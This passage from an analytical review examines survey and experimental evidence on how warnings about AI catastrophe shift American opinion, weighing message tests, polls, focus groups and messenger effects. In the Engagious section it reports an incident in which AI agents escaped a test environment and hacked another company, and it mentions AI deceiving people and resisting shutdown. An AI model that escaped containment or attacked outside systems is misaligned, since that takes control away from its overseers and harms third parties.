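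The average estimate rose most among newcomers to the subject. It rose by 12 points among the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, compared with 3 points among the 32 who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. However, Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. An hour of unfamiliar arguments might have made people realise how little they had known, and so rate their earlier familiarity lower than they would have beforehand.

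### Why do uncontrolled tests report bigger changes?

Concern rose by 7% to 15% of the range of the Observatory's scale. In Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about 3% of the scale's range. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the questions differ.

Tests without a control group can show larger effects partly because they don't subtract changes in concern that would have happened without the warning. Suppose concern rises by 1.2 points among people who watch a video about rogue AI, and by 0.5 points in a control group that watches a video about gardening, perhaps because people have had longer to think about AI. The estimated effect of the warning is then 0.7 points. Without the control group, it would be 1.2.

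Some measures can also only go up. The Observatory asked people to list three possible causes of human extinction before and after the article or video, and counted them as more aware if they added AI or moved it up the list. On average, 40% did so in the first study. But the Observatory counted people who moved AI down the list as showing no effect, so even random changes to the lists would have registered as an increase in awareness. People who have just watched a video about AI are also likely to think of AI when asked for three dangers, whether or not the video convinced them.

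Wilson's question has a different problem, because it relies on people knowing how much a text changed their minds. Someone who was already worried may say a text made them "more concerned" when they only mean they agreed with it. Friends and family also have a reason to be encouraging.

Dropout can also make a change look larger. At Harvard, 129 people completed the first survey, but 40 of them can't be matched to a second one. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the average change among those who remained would overstate the effect on the whole audience.

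But some of the gap may be real. An hour with an author, or a full television segment, should have more effect than a few headlines. The Observatory ran its tests in December 2022 and April 2023, when fewer people had heard the argument, so the warnings may have been new to more participants. Some controlled studies have also found large changes, such as the 29.4-point drop on Brodeur and colleagues' environment question. A large change in a study without controls could therefore be real, but nobody can tell how much of it the warning caused.

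### Which policies gained support?

| Policy | Study | Subject of the warning | Change in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With a control group** | | | |
| Federal agency for AI | Roniger | Catastrophe | Higher after all three articles |
| Six-month pause on some AI development | Roniger | Catastrophe | Largest effect from the fear article |
| Any political intervention on AI and automation | Battiston and colleagues | Jobs | +6.7 percentage points |
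| Stricter environmental rules for AI companies | Brodeur and colleagues | Electricity use | +5.4 on a scale from −100 to 100 |
| Retraining or universal basic income | Menon and Zhang, reported by UC Merced | Jobs | No meaningful change |
| **Without a control group** | | | |
| Six-month pause by AI companies | Existential Risk Observatory | Existential risk | "Yes" rose from 24% to 39% |
| Government-imposed pause | Existential Risk Observatory | Existential risk | "Yes" rose from 22% to 35% |

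Warnings seem to increase support most for policies that restrain AI or the companies that build it. Support for policies that would help workers cope with AI increased less, perhaps because people already have firm views on them. For example, someone who thinks a universal basic income is unaffordable has a reason to oppose it whatever they believe about AI, but few people had an opinion about a federal AI agency before being surveyed.

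The figures on a pause come from the Existential Risk Observatory's April 2023 tests, and several of the items tested argued for a pause. In the CNN video, the computer scientist Stuart Russell explained why AI experiments must be paused, and in the CNBC video, the psychologist Gary Marcus made the case for a six-month pause. Support for a pause by AI companies was highest after these two videos, at 54% each, according to *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*. Support for a pause fell in one of the Fox News surveys, even though average concern rose after both Fox items. Viewers may therefore have been responding to the case for a pause as much as to the description of the danger.

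Roniger's hope article and the statements used by Battiston and colleagues also described both a danger and something to do about it, so the same question applies to them. To separate their effects, researchers could give one group only the warning, another only the argument for the policy, and a third both.

Battiston and colleagues found that all three of their statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for redistribution. Even people who had just read that AI would create jobs became a little more favourable to measures such as higher minimum wages or unemployment benefits. Thinking about AI and the economy may be enough to produce this effect without a warning. Comparing only the pessimistic statement with no statement would therefore have wrongly suggested that the warning caused it.

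Greater concern about AI doesn't always bring greater support for regulation. In a comment on the Oxford study, Roniger noted that Republicans already saw more risk from AI but were less supportive of regulating it. A message that only made them more worried might not address their objection, which could be to federal agencies in general.

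## Which framing do people pick when the messages compete?

In October 2025, Americans asked to choose between messages about AI favoured warnings about jobs and children and put existential risk last. In another poll that autumn, extinction tied for first among reasons not to build superhuman AI. Both results can be right, because picking the message most likely to prompt action is different from judging whether a danger would justify stopping a technology. Neither study shows which message changes more minds. Most of the organisations behind these tests campaign on AI or advise campaigners, so they have a stake in the results.

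### Jobs and children against extinction

The most direct comparison is the MaxDiff test by Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for the campaign agency Blue State, the European think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. The test compared messages about existential risk with messages about jobs, children, inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction, using three messages of similar length for each theme.

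Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest success. People tended to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk scored lowest. The three messages about children got similar scores, which suggests that the theme appeals to people regardless of wording.

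According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The result for that age group may be due to chance, since a sample of this size would normally include only about 120 people that young.

Trippenbach and colleagues take the risk of extinction seriously and want governments to guard against it. They argue that anger about everyday harms could lead to safety testing, audits and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. However, the low score for existential risk in their study supports the strategy they recommend, and they wrote all 18 messages themselves.

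### How does MaxDiff turn choices into scores?

Each of the 1,063 respondents saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. The 18 messages were shown 63,780 times in total, or about 3,540 times each.

The simplest MaxDiff score for a message is:

score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) / times shown

The score is +1 if people choose the message as best every time they see it, and −1 if they always choose it as worst. Here are four invented messages:

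| Message | Times shown | Chosen best | Chosen worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 3,540 | 1,240 | 530 | +0.20 |
| Bland | 3,540 | 350 | 350 | 0 |
| Divisive | 3,540 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 0 |
| Unpopular | 3,540 | 530 | 1,240 | −0.20 |

The bland and divisive messages have the same score, but a campaign might use them very differently. People chose the divisive message as best more often than they chose the popular one. The divisive message might suit a group that needs a few thousand committed volunteers and doesn't mind annoying everyone else.

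One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it pulled down the score for the whole theme. Without it, the theme averaged zero. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that mental health messages could work for some parts of the public and not for others.

Every question produces one best and one worst choice, so the scores of all 18 messages average zero, however persuasive they are as a group. The scores also depend on which messages are included. Adding three more jobs messages would probably lower the scores of jobs messages, because they would compete with one another more often. Other rankings based on choices also depend on which options are included. For example, *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) used votes from the US public to rank fears and hopes about AI.

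Sampling error is a minor problem here. For a message that people choose about as often as the average one, the margin of error is between 0.02 and 0.04 before weighting. It is above 0.02 because three answers from one person contain less information than one answer each from three people.

The small number of messages matters more. Three sentences represent everything a campaign could say about existential risk, and one poor sentence can make a whole theme score badly. Suppose the therapist message had scored −0.30 while the other two averaged zero. The theme would then have scored −0.10, and a reader might have concluded that people don't care about mental health. Writing 20 messages per theme would help, but surveying 10,000 people instead of 1,063 wouldn't fix the problem. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only a few of the many possible messages.

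### Does the winning message change minds?

MaxDiff measures which message people judge most compelling, and people may judge a message compelling because they already agree with it. For example, 70 out of 100 people might already support AI regulation because they fear for their jobs. All 70 might pick the jobs message, but it wouldn't change their minds. If 10 of the other 30 picked the extinction message because it gave them a reason to support regulation that they had never considered, the extinction message would persuade more people even though fewer picked it.

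The jobs message might persuade many of the undecided, while people who choose the extinction message might already believe it. The scores would look the same if the reverse were true.

AI Impacts' decoy argument about music ranked high for being compelling but low for raising p(doom), which is slight evidence that people can find an argument compelling without being persuaded by it. Seismic would need a randomized message experiment to find out which of the 18 messages persuades most.

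Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would make people act, but their focus groups give reason to doubt that the jobs message would prompt political action. Participants cared deeply about employment but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Someone who thinks this way could pick the jobs message as the most compelling and respond by retraining.

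MaxDiff also makes respondents choose between messages, though a campaign can combine them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a script that begins with current problems, such as jobs and harm to children, and ends with catastrophe.

### Why might extinction messages lose?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why people respond poorly to warnings of extinction. The message test didn't examine any of them, because it didn't measure how much the messages reminded people of death, how well people understood exponential growth, or whether they related a message to themselves. But some of the results fit the explanations better than others.

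One explanation is that reminders of death make people defensive. According to terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s, people respond to such reminders by protecting their self-esteem and existing worldview. On this account, a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches people's attention but then leads them to dismiss it.

If avoiding thoughts of death fully explained why the extinction messages failed, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have failed too, but they did better than those about inequality. Focus group participants also repeatedly brought up the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after long involvement with chatbots, and children was one of the two strongest themes. A defender of the theory could reply that people mainly avoid thoughts of their own death, and that extinction is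 the only theme in which their own death is certain.

Another explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose an AI system's ability doubles every six months. After five years, or ten doublings, it has grown 1,024-fold. Someone who expects each six months to add only as much as the first will predict an 11-fold increase. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this bias makes rapid self-improvement by AI feel unrealistic, along with scenarios such as *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how superhuman AI might arrive. Research has found the bias even in highly educated people who know about it.

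This could explain why people think of extinction as remote, but not why messages about inequality and mental health also did badly. Researchers could easily test it by showing half the participants a chart of how quickly AI has improved and checking whether existential messages score higher with that group.

The third explanation is that people struggle to engage with dangers that don't feel personal, such as an AI takeover. Taken literally, this means jobs messages should appeal most to workers, and messages about children to parents. Yet people aged 65 and over, many of them retired, responded most strongly to both themes, and people without children ranked the children theme second. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that older people are worried about their children and grandchildren. That is plausible, but if dangers to anyone a person cares about feel personal, it's harder to see why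 extinction, which would kill all of them, doesn't feel personal too.

Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss an apparent exception, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion even though nobody had experienced a full nuclear war. They reply that people knew the images of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that millions still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. No AI disaster has left people with comparable images or memories.

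Trippenbach and colleagues use Google searches to support their argument that vivid cases move people. Searches for "AI extinction" remained very low even after the Center for AI Safety's statement and the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when Adam Raine's death was in the news. The timing fits their view that people judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example. But Raine's parents also sued OpenAI that month, and news of the lawsuit could have led people to search for regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that search data is volatile and only illustrative.

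A simpler possibility is that people choose the dangers they consider more likely or more urgent. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments thought immediate harms were much more likely than existential ones. When Rethink Priorities asked people why they disagreed with the extinction statement, the most common answer was that other problems matter more. These answers don't rule out the theory, since people who avoid thoughts of death may not realize or admit it. But they do show that people could prefer a message about jobs without having a hidden fear of death.

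### A poll in which extinction came joint first

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 US adults conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. "Replacement" and "extinction" were among the top reasons people gave for not developing advanced AI. The institute, which commissioned the poll, was founded to steer powerful technologies away from extreme, large-scale risks and organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause.

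People didn't come up with these reasons themselves. They first read a description of superhuman AI as systems that far exceed the best humans at almost all mental tasks. The description mentioned enormous benefits and extreme risks. They then rated whether each of six risks was a good or bad reason not to develop it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the share who called each one a good reason, and breaks it down by how well people scored on a test about what AI can already do:

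| Reason not to develop superhuman AI | All | High score | Moderate score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential extinction of humanity | 66% | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| AI systems becoming impossible to control | 66% | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Replacing human decision-making | 65% | 75% | 65% | 49% |
| Concentration of power in whoever creates it | 65% | 75% | 65% | 48% |
| Systems improving beyond human intervention | 64% | 75% | 63% | 52% |
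| Transformation of human society and values | 61% | 66% | 61% | 50% |

The top five reasons are within two points of one another, so extinction has no clear lead over the other four. The results also show no clear preference between the extinction and disempowerment framings. People seem to have treated both as good reasons to stop, and perhaps as parts of the same danger.

Between 22% and 24% called each of these risks a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some presumably thought the risk unlikely or the benefits greater. Others may have misread the scale, since a person who thinks human extinction would be very bad could easily tick "very bad" and so rate the risk instead of the reason. If many people did this, the poll understates how seriously the public takes all six risks.

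Among people with high scores on the knowledge test, 79% called extinction a good reason, compared with 48% of those with low scores. People earned points for saying that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, so anyone inclined to believe alarming things about AI would score higher. The gap is therefore weak evidence that learning about AI makes people more worried about extinction. In a study by the website Clearer Thinking that same month, people's own ratings of their knowledge had no detectable relationship with their concern about AI.

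### Can both results be right?

Someone could give both sets of answers without contradicting herself. For example, a warehouse worker might think there is a 2% chance that superhuman AI would kill everyone. If Bryson Gillette asks whether extinction is a good reason not to build it, she says yes, because she thinks that risk is far too high. If Seismic asks which message would make her contact her representative, she picks the one about jobs, because her warehouse has just ordered robots.

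Unlike Seismic, the Future of Life Institute asked people to imagine superhuman AI and consider what might justify stopping it. People can call extinction a good reason without thinking it likely or feeling any urge to act. Seismic asked about people's current motivation, which depends on how probable, close and fixable a problem seems.

The answer format also affects the result. A person can call all six reasons "very good", but a MaxDiff question requires them to reject something, so a slight but widespread preference for the jobs reason can make it the clear winner.

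The two studies also compared extinction with different harms. The list of reasons not to build superhuman AI didn't include children's safety or unemployment. "Mass unemployment" appeared on a separate list about expert-level AI, meaning systems that perform as well as skilled professionals. On that list, 61% called it a good reason not to develop the technology, slightly fewer than the 64% who said the same of a form of loss of control, systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways.

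How two dangers of AI compare in a poll depends heavily on the question. In a March 2025 YouGov poll, 74% were concerned about AI concentrating power in technology companies and 37% were concerned that AI could end the human race. When Bryson Gillette asked about the same two dangers as reasons not to build superhuman AI, they were one point apart. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless says that the YouGov poll had similar findings.

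Seismic and the Future of Life Institute each obtained a result that suits its strategy. The choice of question is enough to produce the difference, so this isn't evidence of dishonesty. Seismic's question is more useful to a campaigner who wants to know which message will draw people to a town hall meeting, while the Future of Life Institute's is more useful for finding out whether people would regard extinction as a legitimate reason for a ban.

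### Sixteen concerns on one scale

Travis M.'s *What concerns people about AI?* reports a Clearer Thinking study in which 403 Americans rated 16 concerns, including jobs and superintelligence, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned") in October 2025. Clearer Thinking has no obvious stake in which concern ranks highest, though it recruited participants through its own platform, Positly.

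Eliminating jobs ranked fourth, behind misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. Handing over more and more control to AI ranked seventh, and superintelligence ranked thirteenth, just behind people secretly using AI for tasks such as schoolwork. This agrees with Seismic's finding that jobs beat existential risk, even though people here could give both the top rating.

Jobs might still have lost the MaxDiff test if Seismic had included misinformation or scams. In Seismic's five-country survey, slightly more people were concerned about AI disrupting relationships than jobs, but Clearer Thinking's participants ranked AI relationships fifteenth out of 16. This may be because Clearer Thinking described adults falling in love with chatbots, whereas Seismic's messages were about children. People may object much more to a chatbot befriending a child than to one dating a consenting adult.

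Many of the confidence intervals in the middle of the list overlap, so the exact order there means little. Average concern about superintelligence was still above 2, or "somewhat concerned", and only AI suffering averaged below that.

Travis M. also found that people who worried about one thing tended to worry about the rest. A single factor accounted for about half the variation in the ratings. MaxDiff removes differences in overall worry by design, so someone terrified of everything can make the same choices as someone mildly bothered by everything.

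The study also included a randomized experiment in which 200 people read a one-sentence definition of each concern and 203 others read the definition plus a longer description with examples. For superintelligence, the short version mentioned possible harm to humanity, and the long version ended with the possible end of all life on earth. Average concern across all 16 topics was 0.14 points higher in the group that read the longer descriptions, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

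Travis M. concludes that more detail doesn't meaningfully increase concern, but the study is too small to support this. The estimated increase is 0.14. If people's average ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.9, which is plausible on this scale, the confidence interval would run from roughly −0.04 to 0.32. An increase of 0.14 is 3.5% of the scale's range, about the same proportion as the effect of Hoes and Gilardi's existential headlines on ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm.

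### Quotations without names

The Institute for Family Studies, a US research group that has campaigned against federal limits on state AI laws, tested real quotations. It surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with extra respondents in six states (Toscano and Stone, 2026, *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*). It showed the quotations in random order and removed the speakers' names so that people would judge the words alone.

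| Speaker | Main point | Agree |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must exercise moral discernment | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and installs a powerful elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will bring enormous gains through faster science | 38% |
| David Sacks, White House AI adviser | America must cut red tape so that its companies win | 35% |
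| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

None of the quotations was about extinction, so the test can't show how that framing compares with present harms. The pope's lead doesn't show that a moral message beats an economic one, because few people would object to asking engineers to think about justice, while many would find Hawley's sweeping accusation overstated. People can also agree with a mild statement without seeing it as a reason to act.

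In another part of the survey, Toscano and Stone compared the two kinds of harm more directly by asking when AI companies should face major fines or penalties. Seventy percent supported this if an AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70% if it gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69% if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. Only 43% did so for incorrect help with studying. Penalties for a rogue AI drew about as much support as penalties for the harm to children that Trippenbach and colleagues consider so emotionally powerful. But a power cut is far less severe than extinction, and people were judging who should pay for the damage, not how likely it was.

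The institute also ran a randomized experiment on voting. Respondents learned that a Democratic or Republican candidate held one of three positions on AI, and said whether this made them more or less likely to support the candidate. The positions were making companies liable for harms to children, limiting state regulation, and speeding up permits for data centres' power supply. Liability for harms to children was popular with both Trump and Harris voters, but the experiment did not test it against preventing a catastrophe. Toscano and Stone warn against taking people's reports about switching votes too literally.

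Toscano and Stone say they tried to word everything neutrally. They cite complaints that the survey favoured AI as evidence that it wasn't biased against AI. That is weak evidence, since people who hate AI may think even a neutral question is biased in its favour.

### An advert for Democrats

In *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works with Democrats, combines polling from December 2025 to March 2026 with experiments on more than 1,000 political videos. The firm reports that videos with "AI-specific populism" increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did.

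The example script says, "Within 5 years, AI is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs." It accuses large corporations of planning to keep all the profits, then promises anyone who loses their job to AI a new job, guaranteed health care and protection from losing their home. Corporations and billionaires who profit from AI would pay for this. An increase in support could come from fear of AI, dislike of billionaires or the appeal of guaranteed health care. Blue Rose also measured support for a party, and the video might move a voter towards the Democrats without making them more worried about AI.

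The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that argues for faster innovation and against what it calls anti-technology populism, published a hostile review titled *Polling as Propaganda*. It says the 75% figure has no credible basis and accuses Blue Rose of "optimizing disinformation". The script doesn't name a source for the projection. If the projection is false, honest campaigners can also learn little from the test, because an advert with a smaller number might be less effective.

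ITIF makes another good objection about forced choices. Blue Rose asked whether government should prioritise helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if this limits technology companies' profits, or giving those companies incentives to outcompete the world, even if they profit while eliminating US jobs. Respondents favoured helping workers by 58% to 20%. They could not choose both help and incentives, and choosing incentives meant accepting job losses. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much innovation people would give up to protect workers.

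Some of ITIF's review is less fair. It complains that Blue Rose highlighted the 69% who think AI smarter than humans would be mostly harmful, but buried a balanced result, that 44% are optimistic about AI's development and 41% pessimistic. Both results are on the same slide. ITIF leaves out a less balanced result from that slide, that only 18% were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society and 39% were pessimistic. ITIF also says that talk of a rigged economy primed respondents. But Blue Rose asked in December whether the economy is rigged, and asked about AI and jobs in separate surveys in March.

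In March, 52% were concerned that they or a family member would lose their job within a year, but 56% were concerned about this happening because of AI. ITIF doesn't mention that this is odd, since anyone worried about losing a job to AI should also be worried about losing a job. As with AI researchers' estimates of catastrophe, naming a cause may have made the event easier to imagine. Some of the concern about AI and jobs in such polls may therefore come from the wording of the question.

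## What makes a warning about catastrophe believable?

Warnings about an AI catastrophe seem to be more believable when the speaker can point to something AI has already done, though the evidence comes from focus groups and is only suggestive. In randomized experiments, vivid stories and the authority of the messenger have mostly had small or inconsistent effects, but few of those experiments were about catastrophe.

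### Company leaders or a real break-in?

Engagious ran its dial tests on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026, with conservative and liberal men and women. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, as the reason to take catastrophic risks seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents escaped a restricted test environment and hacked another company. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded speculative in July now seemed plausible to both conservatives and liberals.

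The August script had four parts, in this order:

1. Current problems, including jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. The Hugging Face incident.
3. Future dangers, including people using AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, and AI threatening humans by itself.
4. Specific government rules.

Engagious had always planned to open with current problems, so that agreement on those would give the speaker credibility when the script turned to catastrophe. It hadn't expected to need a real incident, the break-in, between the two. But it doesn't report trying any other order, so it's unclear whether a script that opened with the break-in would have worked as well.

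The July groups supported the proposed rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe. There were six:

- The US Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks.
- AI companies would have to report worrying incidents.
- They would also need a "kill switch" for emergencies.
- The government would tighten export controls on AI chips.
- States could pass AI safety laws if Congress did nothing.
- Citizens would have more say over data centres.

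A campaign for these rules may therefore not need to convince people that extinction is likely. Several of them appeal to people for other reasons. Someone who wants to keep chips away from China can support export controls without worrying about rogue AI, and conservatives were especially concerned about China. The result might not hold for more drastic policies, such as a pause in AI development, where fear seemed to matter more in Roniger's experiment.

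People can believe a warning and still doubt the remedy. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific rules to "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that the rules would work, since companies might ignore them or the government might enforce them badly.

### Why can't the focus groups settle it?

Engagious changed several things between the rounds. Besides adding the break-in, it removed the three executives. If conservatives disliked those men, removing them could have helped even without a new example. In the August script, Engagious also acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction. Participants responded by naming films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which may have made the danger easier to picture. Engagious also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't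 believe about themselves, with the more popular claim that AI is dehumanizing.

Engagious didn't randomly assign people to the July or August script, so the August participants may have been easier to persuade from the start. News coverage of the break-in is less likely to explain the difference, because most August participants learned about it in the session. One horrified participant can also influence a whole group. If each round had one group of each type, the finding about conservatives compares only two conversations in July with two in August. Engagious calls the effect of the new account sizable, but its summary gives no group sizes or dial scores.

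A randomized experiment could separate these explanations by giving people the executives' warnings, the account of the break-in, both or neither. If the account worked equally well with and without the warnings, conservatives' distrust of the executives would be a poor explanation for the improvement in August.

A real incident is likely to be persuasive because it is evidence. Someone who doubts that AI agents could escape their developers' control has to reconsider after learning that some did. An executive's prediction gives the doubter a reason to reconsider only if they trust the executive. But the break-in is much weaker evidence that AI could kill everyone, because hacking a company is far easier than killing everyone.

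### Does the messenger matter?

A warning can be especially convincing when it goes against the speaker's interests, as when a tobacco executive says that cigarettes kill. AI executives' warnings about their own products may lack this advantage, because many people suspect that the warnings help them. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), the former technology executive Steve Dowling says that such talk is partly about fundraising and partly about companies justifying their existence. Amodei, for example, has argued that the responsible course is to build the most powerful AI, with strong guardrails, before less careful competitors do, which an investor could take as a reason to fund his company. Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, told Axios that some executives see the warnings as genuine concern. An executive can also sincerely believe a warning that helps the business.

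Polls suggest that company leaders are poor messengers for much of the public. According to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), 13% of Americans trusted the heads of AI companies "a lot" to make decisions about AI in May 2026, and 34% didn't trust them at all, while 54% had "a lot" or "some" trust in independent scientists. The 13% leaves out people with "some" trust, so the real gap is smaller than 41 points. The question was also about making decisions, not giving warnings, and someone who doesn't trust technology executives to govern AI may easily believe that they are building something dangerous.

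In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, the sources people trusted for guidance on AI safety included international bodies, independent technology journalists, and AI researchers at universities and nonprofits, though one in five people trusted nobody. But researchers affiliated with the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they doubt that AI scientists are prudent.

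None of this shows that a different messenger would change people's minds. Brodeur and colleagues tested that directly by randomly attributing their texts about AI and the environment to either a scientist or a journalist. The attribution significantly affected only one of many outcomes, interest in an AI-enabled fridge. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered expectations for the environment by 28 points when attributed to a scientist and by 30 when attributed to a journalist.

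This doesn't rule out a moderate effect on support for regulation. The scientist's warning raised support for stricter rules by 7.6 points, and the combined result implies that the journalist's raised it by about 3.3. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would be roughly −2 to 11 points. The two messengers were also quite similar, because the journalist was reporting what scientists had found. An experiment comparing a scientist with the head of an AI company would be a better test of what happened in the dial tests.

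### One victim or many

Stories about a single named victim often move people more than statistics about thousands. For an honours thesis, Tabi Ward led an experiment testing whether this also applies to AI. Ward and colleagues describe the experiment in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. The 1,794 participants, from the US, the UK and Australia, each read a short story about a risk such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. One version of each story followed an individual victim, and the other used statistics to describe the scale of the problem.

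Concern rose after all the stories, but there was no control group, so the difference between the two versions is more informative. Concern was very slightly lower after the statistical version (b = −0.06, p = 0.016). On a five-point scale, a difference of 0.06 points would be 1.5% of the range.

The post doesn't give the length of the scale, but the p-value allows a rough estimate that doesn't depend on it. A p-value of 0.016 means that the estimate is about 2.4 standard errors from zero. With two equal groups:

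standardized effect size ≈ 2 × 2.4 / √1,794 ≈ 0.11

An effect size of 0.11 is about half of the 0.2 that psychologists commonly call small. The true figure is probably lower, because 0.11 is too high if the analysis adjusted for how concerned people were before reading.

Ward and colleagues conclude that vividness fully explains the difference. Readers rated the individual stories more vivid (one figure caption in the post states the reverse, apparently by mistake), and the statistical path through vividness accounts for −0.04 of the −0.06. Whether the risk felt controllable made almost no difference. But the remaining −0.02 has a confidence interval of about −0.07 to 0.03, so the part that vividness doesn't explain could be zero or as large as the whole effect. Vividness also might not be the cause, since readers already alarmed by a story may rate it as more vivid for that reason.

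The experiment provides little evidence about extinction warnings, because no story described extinction and most were based on news reports of present harms. The exception was a story about a fictional future victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, which was the most compelling. This suggests that a story can be compelling without a real victim, but it is only one story, and people already know what poison does.

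Ward and colleagues also suggest replacing abstract thought experiments with scenarios that are easier to imagine. One of their abstract examples is an AI asked to copy a strawberry down to the last cell. They prefer a description of AI systems earning money and renting more computers until there are billions of them. They didn't test either scenario.

### Do vivid stories lead to support for policies?

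Making a danger feel close is easier than changing what people want done about it. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an AI system helped people write stories about their own lives in an imagined future. In one experiment, the stories were about hackers attacking satellites and disrupting the participant's daily life. In the other, they were about cuts to the training of medical specialists that delayed an appointment by 14 months. The table shows the differences, in standard deviations, between participants who wrote these stories and others who read an expert-written story on the same general topic.

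| Topic | Participants | How close the risk felt | Support for policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite cybersecurity | 894 | +0.38 | +0.54 |
| Science funding | 1,007 | +0.36 | +0.16 |

The stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but the effect on policy views was more than three times as large for satellites. Science funding is more polarized, so people may have had firmer opinions about it. In the science funding experiment, policy views changed by 0.32 standard deviations among people who knew little about the subject and hardly at all among the rest. Ashkinaze and colleagues also used different policy questions in the two experiments, which could explain some of the gap.

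A vivid message can also change feelings without detectably changing policy views. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,654 American parents to read a factual climate report, an AI-generated letter from a person in the future, or a similar letter supposedly from their own future child. Both letters increased empathic concern for future generations, but neither detectably changed support for climate policy or donations to an environmental charity.

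AI catastrophe may be more like satellite security than climate change, since few people have settled views on how to prevent it. That would make vivid warnings more useful. But a realistic personal story about the end of humanity is much harder to write than one about a phone losing its signal, which most people can easily imagine.

### Does it help to say that experts agree?

Campaigners often cite experts to show that AI risk is a serious concern. The closest experiments to testing this approach are about the benefits of AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments based on the gateway belief model. According to this model, learning that scientists agree leads people to see more agreement among scientists, then to change their own beliefs and feelings, and finally to become more supportive of action.

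The messages made people think that more scientists agreed. This led to more favourable beliefs and more hope, which in turn increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness. Hope mattered more when people thought scientists worked together effectively, and beliefs mattered more when they didn't. An indirect effect like this doesn't guarantee that a message increases support overall. The message might also annoy people who feel they are being told what to think, which could cancel out the gain.

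These results don't carry over easily to warnings. A message that works by making people hopeful about AI has a different emotional effect from one about extinction. Scientists also don't agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is, so an honest message could say only that many of them take the risk seriously.

Even when scientists agree on a danger, telling people so may not make them much more worried. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* reports on 10,527 people, some of whom read a message about this consensus. The message corrected many misperceptions about how far scientists agree (0.47 standard deviations) but barely changed worry (0.05, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.10) and didn't directly increase support for public action.

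In AI Impacts' poll, the argument from expert opinion did worst of all eleven at raising p(doom). A reader commenting on the post suggested that the probability it cited was too low. Participants read that experts give human extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%, but the median participant had already answered 11%, so those who trusted experts had a reason to lower their estimates. The groups were small, so the last place could also be due to chance. Researchers could test the explanation by telling some people that experts put the risk at 5%, and others only that many experts are worried.

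## How far do these results hold outside the survey?

Survey experiments probably overstate how much one warning about AI changes opinion in ordinary life. They usually measure people's answers within minutes, before anyone has argued back. In follow-up studies of other messages, more than half the effect often disappears within a few weeks. The experiments also reveal little about whether warnings make people act. In a large 2026 study of other political causes, the messages that changed minds most weren't the ones that produced the most petition signatures.

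### Who takes part, and what do they guess?

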